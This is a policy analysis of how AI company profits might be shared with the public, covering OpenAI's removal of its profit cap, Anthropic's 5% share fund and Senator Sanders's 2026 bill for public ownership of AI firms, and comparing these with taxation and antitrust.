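By the end of 2024, OpenAI's unusual structure was making it harder to raise money (Fortune, 2024). In *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans*, the journalist Garrison Lovely noted reports that investors in its two latest rounds could demand $26.6 billion back if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. Former employees, Nobel laureates and civil society leaders objected that no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, could have blocked the change.

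In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In the same announcement, Altman wrote that the company would move to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He argued that capped profits had made sense when it seemed one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many successful AGI companies.

Lovely replied that if OpenAI no longer expected enormous profits, the caps would not matter and investors would have no reason to want them gone. That objection is fair for the first investors, whose cap was 100 times their stake, but weaker for later ones. An investor capped at seven times its stake could reach that limit if the company did very well by ordinary standards, without anyone building AGI.

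OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares in a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also appoints all the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

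The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. If the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, equivalent to growth of more than about 16.6% a year, the Foundation gets additional shares, and the higher the price is above that level, the more it gets.

OpenAI said it wanted ordinary shares to help it raise capital and keep skilled staff, and that the nonprofit would still control it. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, added that the Foundation would now have major resources "before AGI arrives". Under the cap, the Foundation might have waited many years for any money. Its latest tax filing shows $140.2 billion in equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to *The New York Times*, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity,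 With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants in 2025 and has committed $25 billion to health and to reducing the risks of AI.

### What the nonprofit gained and lost

A simplified example shows when each arrangement pays the nonprofit more. Suppose the capped claims of all investors and employees total C, the company is worth V, and the nonprofit gets the rest. The nonprofit's share is zero until V exceeds C, and (V − C)/V after that. It passes 26% when V is about 1.35 times C and reaches 90% when V is 10 times C. The real value of C is not public, so the table assumes $1 trillion.

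| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Value of a 26% stake, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The Foundation does better with shares if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as people in 2019 imagined AGI might make it. The warrant would narrow the gap, but OpenAI's description doesn't give the number of shares. For the warrant alone to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90%, the company would have to issue it 640 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

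The cap looks less generous if it was going to rise by 20% a year. Claims of $1 trillion would then have grown to about $2.5 trillion after five years and $6.2 trillion after ten, and the company would have had to be worth about 1.35 times those larger claims before the cap gave the Foundation more than a 26% stake would. The comparison also leaves out new shares sold to later investors, which would reduce the Foundation's percentage.

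Critics objected mainly that the nonprofit would lose the largest gains. Fortune (2025) reported their concern that profits meant for charity would go to OpenAI's investors, founders and employees. *OpenAI Can Not Have Money Both Ways* (2025), a column in Advisor Perspectives, named Khosla Ventures, Infosys and Peter Thiel among the early investors who could benefit most if profits grew enough. On the assumptions in the table, the nonprofit gets more money in the likelier, smaller successes but gives up most of the money in the extreme ones, so the critics are right about the outcomes that a windfall clause is supposed to cover.

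### Who could change the terms

OpenAI's history shows that a company can weaken such a promise years before any windfall. One case can't show how often such promises fail, though, and OpenAI was unusual in starting as a nonprofit and then needing so much outside money. O'Keefe and colleagues worried about a company that had become too powerful to sue, but OpenAI changed its terms while it still depended on investors, partly because of their bargaining power.

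OpenAI's cap also lacked an incentive that Bova and colleagues found in the race model, where companies would want to stay in a clause because leaving would release their rivals too. The cap applied only to OpenAI, so dropping it did not free any competitor from a similar promise.

The profit cap was meant to benefit the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI had reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The people who agreed to the new terms on the nonprofit's behalf were also responsible for the company, which wanted to raise money. They had independent financial advisers and approved the terms unanimously. Most directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the company's board.

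A windfall clause would instead make the money payable to an outside distributor, which would have to agree to any change and could sue if the company stopped paying. The distributor might still accept a deal like the Foundation's, since a certain 26% can be worth more than a small chance of 90%. But it would not also be responsible for the company's fundraising. Bridge's problem would remain, because a distributor suing in 2025 would have had to persuade a court to put a value on profits that might never exist.

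The attorneys general came closest to being an outside enforcer. OpenAI says it made several changes after talking to them. The nonprofit kept control of the company, but OpenAI dropped the profit cap.

Elon Musk, an early donor who now runs a competing AI company, sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had broken a promise to remain a nonprofit. At the 2026 trial, a lawyer reminded him of his earlier testimony that capped profits would not violate that promise. Musk answered, "It depends on how high the cap is," according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026). The jury found that he had sued too late, CBS News reported, so the verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

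## Company pledges and public ownership in 2026, and who would hold control

In April 2026, less than six months after it removed its own profit cap, OpenAI proposed that the United States create a public wealth fund, a publicly held pool of shares whose returns would go to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders later introduced a bill that would take half the shares and half the votes of every large American AI company. In October, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a fund of its own. Of the three plans, only the Sanders bill is meant to give the public a say in what the companies build.

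### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. AI companies would supply part of the starting capital, and a national manager would invest the fund in AI developers and other businesses. Every citizen would have a stake, including people who own no shares today. Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

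OpenAI's policy paper isn't enforceable, so the company would owe nothing unless Congress passed a law or the company signed a contract. In August, OpenAI followed up with grants to 14 independent projects that test or challenge the paper's ideas, which it described in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026). President Trump called for a national wealth fund in a 2025 executive order, and in June 2026 he told reporters he would discuss government stakes with AI companies. But an executive order can't create such a fund, as Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

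OpenAI has also reportedly offered about 5% of its equity. The company's latest valuation as of June was $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), which would make the stake worth $42.6 billion. Divided among roughly 130 million American households, that is about $330 each. If a fund kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value every year, each household would get about $16 a year, or $160 if OpenAI became ten times as valuable. The public would gain little control even if the shares carried votes, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors.

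### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's pledge is more specific. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and said its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value "above a set baseline". Investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion in May, so the first 5% was worth about $50 billion. As with the share-based versions of the Windfall Clause, the fund can receive shares before the company makes a profit.

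How much it would eventually own depends on how Anthropic counts the 50% steps. Each step could build on the previous one, so that the board could add shares when the company reached 1.5 times the baseline, then 2.25 times, then about 3.4 times. Or each step could be half of the original baseline, which puts them at 1.5 times, 2 times and 2.5 times. A tenfold rise contains five steps on the first reading and 18 on the second:

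5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%, or 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%.

| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's stake if steps compound | Fund's stake if steps count from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 3 times | 9% | 13% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |
| 25 times | 19% | 101% |

The last row makes the compounding reading more plausible, since a fund can't own more than the whole company. With a baseline of $1 trillion, the two readings would differ by $2.6 trillion after a tenfold rise. The board's discretion could matter even more, because the board could add nothing and leave the fund with 5% at any valuation.

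The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). An owner normally controls its subsidiary, so Anthropic's board would make the final decisions about the fund unless the company gave that power to someone else.

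Choosing a subsidiary also gives up a possible enforcer, because the state attorneys general who influenced OpenAI's restructuring oversee charities, not the subsidiaries of ordinary companies. Anthropic notes, in explaining its governance, that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove or sue a company's directors. A nonprofit hoping for a grant has none of those rights, and the stockholders would be richer if the fund stayed small.

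The fund would not change who runs Anthropic, either. The company listed its shares in November 2026 with five classes of stock, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes their voting rights. One special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the general vote. The ordinary shares split the other 49.9%, while partners such as Amazon and Google hold nonvoting shares with the same claim on profits. The general vote elects three of the seven directors, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, elects the other four. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

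Even a fund with 41% of the company in ordinary voting shares could not outvote the founders. It probably could not vote at all, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary.

The founders have separately promised to donate 80% of their wealth, and Anthropic matches the shares its employees pledge to charity. These promises and the new fund together cover roughly 20% of the company's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The founders' special share has no claim on profits, so they could give away nearly everything they own and still hold 50.1% of the general vote.

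### The Sanders bill

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, computing equipment, large AI models or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund owned half the company. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, halving its existing owners' stake. Amazon and other companies with mixed businesses would first have 90 days to split off their AI operations. A company that handed over too few shares would owe 60% instead of 50%.

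The new shares must match the existing ones class by class, so a company couldn't meet the requirement with nonvoting stock alone. Applied to Anthropic as written, this rule would give the government half of the founders' special class and half of the class that the Long-Term Benefit Trust uses to elect directors, so neither the founders nor the trust could choose directors alone. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, notes that the bill would override the board decisions and shareholder votes that companies usually need before they issue stock.

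A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast all the fund's votes. The president would nominate four members from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House. The Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. No more than four could belong to the same party, none could own shares in a covered company, and the president could remove them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The commission would publish its votes every quarter.

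It would also place representatives on company boards, instructed to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could put these goals ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. This goes well beyond what the law requires of a public benefit corporation's directors.

In the opinion article *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the public "an equal representation on each company's board". The bill gives the commission as many seats as its shares entitle it to under each company's election rules. Half the votes is enough to block a proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one. A share buyback could quickly give the fund a majority. If the fund and private investors each held 100 shares and the company bought back ten from the private investors, the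 fund would hold 100 of the remaining 190, or 52.6%.

The bill allows Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year on direct payments and on services such as health care and housing. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that this could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the country has about 340 million people. Finding the cash is harder, because Sanders told reporters it would come from dividends, and private owners would receive as much in dividends as the fund. The companies would therefore have to pay out $700 billion a year. By comparison, NVIDIA returned money to shareholders at an annual rate of about $112 billion in its latest quarter. Many AI companies have no profits to distribute, as Sanders acknowledged in Roll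 Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

The tax, which Sanders describes as one-time, applies again whenever a company issues new shares, including shares for its staff. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion, half of which the fund already owns, raises $100 billion. The new investors expect shares worth $100 billion, and the fund receives the same number free. The company is now worth $2.1 trillion, including $200 billion in new shares, so the old shares fall from $2 trillion to $1.9 trillion. The old private owners lose $50 billion, and the fund gains $50 billion overall. This would be a lasting cost for companies that need huge sums for computing.

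The $200 million threshold is also a problem because a company with $199 million in AI revenue owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its shares. The windfall function's brackets avoid this kind of jump.

By August the bill had made no recorded progress since its referral to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 June, according to BillTrack50 (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Before the November midterm elections, Roll Call thought it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. The Congressional Research Service has warned that the bill could face constitutional challenges, IANS (2026) reported. One likely dispute is whether taking half of a company's stock is a tax or a seizure of property for which the government must pay.

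*69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight. It describes the proposal that 69% supported as a requirement that AI companies give half of their shares to a publicly owned fund. Chance error in a random sample of that size is only about two percentage points, but Stanciuc warns that the wording of such questions can affect the answers. People who like the idea of owning shares might still disagree about whether presidential appointees should vote those shares.

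### Whether giving protects the giver

O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that their clause would leave control of AI in private hands. A harsher criticism is that signing it could help companies keep that control. Supporters hoped in 2020 that governments would be less likely to tax a generous company heavily or seize it. Anyone who thinks the government should step in would see this benefit to companies as a drawback.

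Donors who choose their recipients can also gain influence over them. Fortune (2026) reported on Claude Corps, an Anthropic programme that pays fellows to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each and free use of Claude. The grants total only about $4 million, but they may leave hundreds of organisations relying on Anthropic's product and hoping for another grant. OpenAI's 14 policy grants raise a similar concern, since the recipients are studying how society should respond to companies like OpenAI. These programmes do not prove that recipients have softened their views, and a company's grant may let an otherwise unfunded group do useful work.

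A company that gives its money away has less to spend on politics, but political influence costs little compared with the value of these companies. By July 2026 Anthropic had given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonpartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, on condition that none of it went towards influencing elections for public office (Anthropic, 2026). That is about 0.004% of $1 trillion, so Anthropic could give away 41% of its stock and still easily afford a campaign like this. The Public Benefit Fund may not use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving, but the company can still make donations like the one to Public First Action from its other money.

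A better reply is that the recipients could check the companies' power. A well-funded independent body could pay for research, journalism and lawsuits that the companies oppose. It would need money that the donor can't later withhold and managers whom the donor doesn't choose. The distributor in the 2020 clause could meet both conditions, since it could sue to enforce its contract. Anthropic's fund doesn't have that independence as long as Anthropic owns it. Equal payments to everyone would also limit the donor's influence, because the company couldn't use them to reward its allies.

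Paying in shares gives the recipient a financial reason to oppose rules that would hurt the company. The OpenAI Foundation has this problem because most of its wealth is in OpenAI. An outside recipient could sell its shares and invest elsewhere, but it would then miss the extreme gains that a windfall clause is meant to share.

### Taxes, antitrust and public stakes

Instead of relying on voluntary giving, governments could tax AI companies in cash, use antitrust law to break them up or limit their conduct, or, as Sanders proposes, take voting shares in them.

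| | Legitimacy | Global reach | Feasibility | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary giving | The donor sets the terms | Money can go to any country | Needs no new law, but the donor may stop | Little effect while payments are small |
| Taxation | Elected legislatures decide | Most revenue stays in the host country | Tax agencies already exist, but companies can lobby and shift profits | Lowers the return on new investment |
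| Antitrust | Courts apply public law | Customers abroad may get lower prices | Cases take years, and a monopoly may be lawful | More competition, and perhaps a riskier race |
| Voting public stakes | Elected officials choose who votes | One government gets the votes and the money | Needs a law that survives in court | Makes raising capital more expensive |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours taxation if AI permanently reduces the demand for human work. In a June 2026 essay quoted by Roll Call, he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Unlike a fixed pledge, a tax lets legislatures adjust the rate as they learn how large the gains are. But a profits tax collects nothing from a company that is valuable but unprofitable, and a later legislature can repeal it under pressure from the companies that pay it.

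Antitrust addresses market power directly and leaves the proceeds with customers and rival firms. It works less well if AI markets naturally favour a few large suppliers, because the pieces of a broken-up company might merge or fail. Competition could also make development less safe. In the example without a pledge in Bova and colleagues' race model, going from two companies to four would raise the risk of disaster from 83% to 90%. The model leaves out the political dangers of a monopoly, so it doesn't show whether a break-up would be worthwhile.

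Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argued in 2025 for spreading ownership early instead of redistributing the gains later. People who already own shares don't need the winners' consent to be paid, whereas companies that may by then be very powerful could resist a future tax. But people given early ownership may not keep it. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, and many sold them for very little. A public fund that keeps its shares avoids this problem, but somebody has to decide how to vote them.

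Public stakes do worst at sharing gains globally. The Sanders bill states that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity" and that its wealth must benefit humanity, yet the payments would go only to people in the United States, about 4% of the world's population. A voluntary fund can send money anywhere, though Anthropic and OpenAI have not promised other countries a specific share.

The greatest danger of public stakes is that the government would own shares in the companies it regulates. DeHaven, whom Leddy quotes, points out that the federal government also buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI shares, a safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would eventually cost each person about $100 a year, and people would complain to politicians. The bill is meant to limit this conflict by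 forbidding bailouts and requiring the commission to pursue safety as well as solvency. But Congress would still be writing the safety rules while spending money from the shares.

Government votes could also be dangerous because a government with half the votes in every leading AI company could more easily obtain the automated security and surveillance systems that worried Bostrom and colleagues. The commission's fixed terms, party limits and published votes are meant to prevent abuse, but they work only if the president and Senate respect them.

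The bill also forbids the commission to vote its shares in a way that coordinates how rival companies compete. This would stop the government from running the industry as a cartel. It might also stop the commission from using its votes to slow all the leading companies at once, although Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down. If the commission slowed only one company, its rivals could overtake it.
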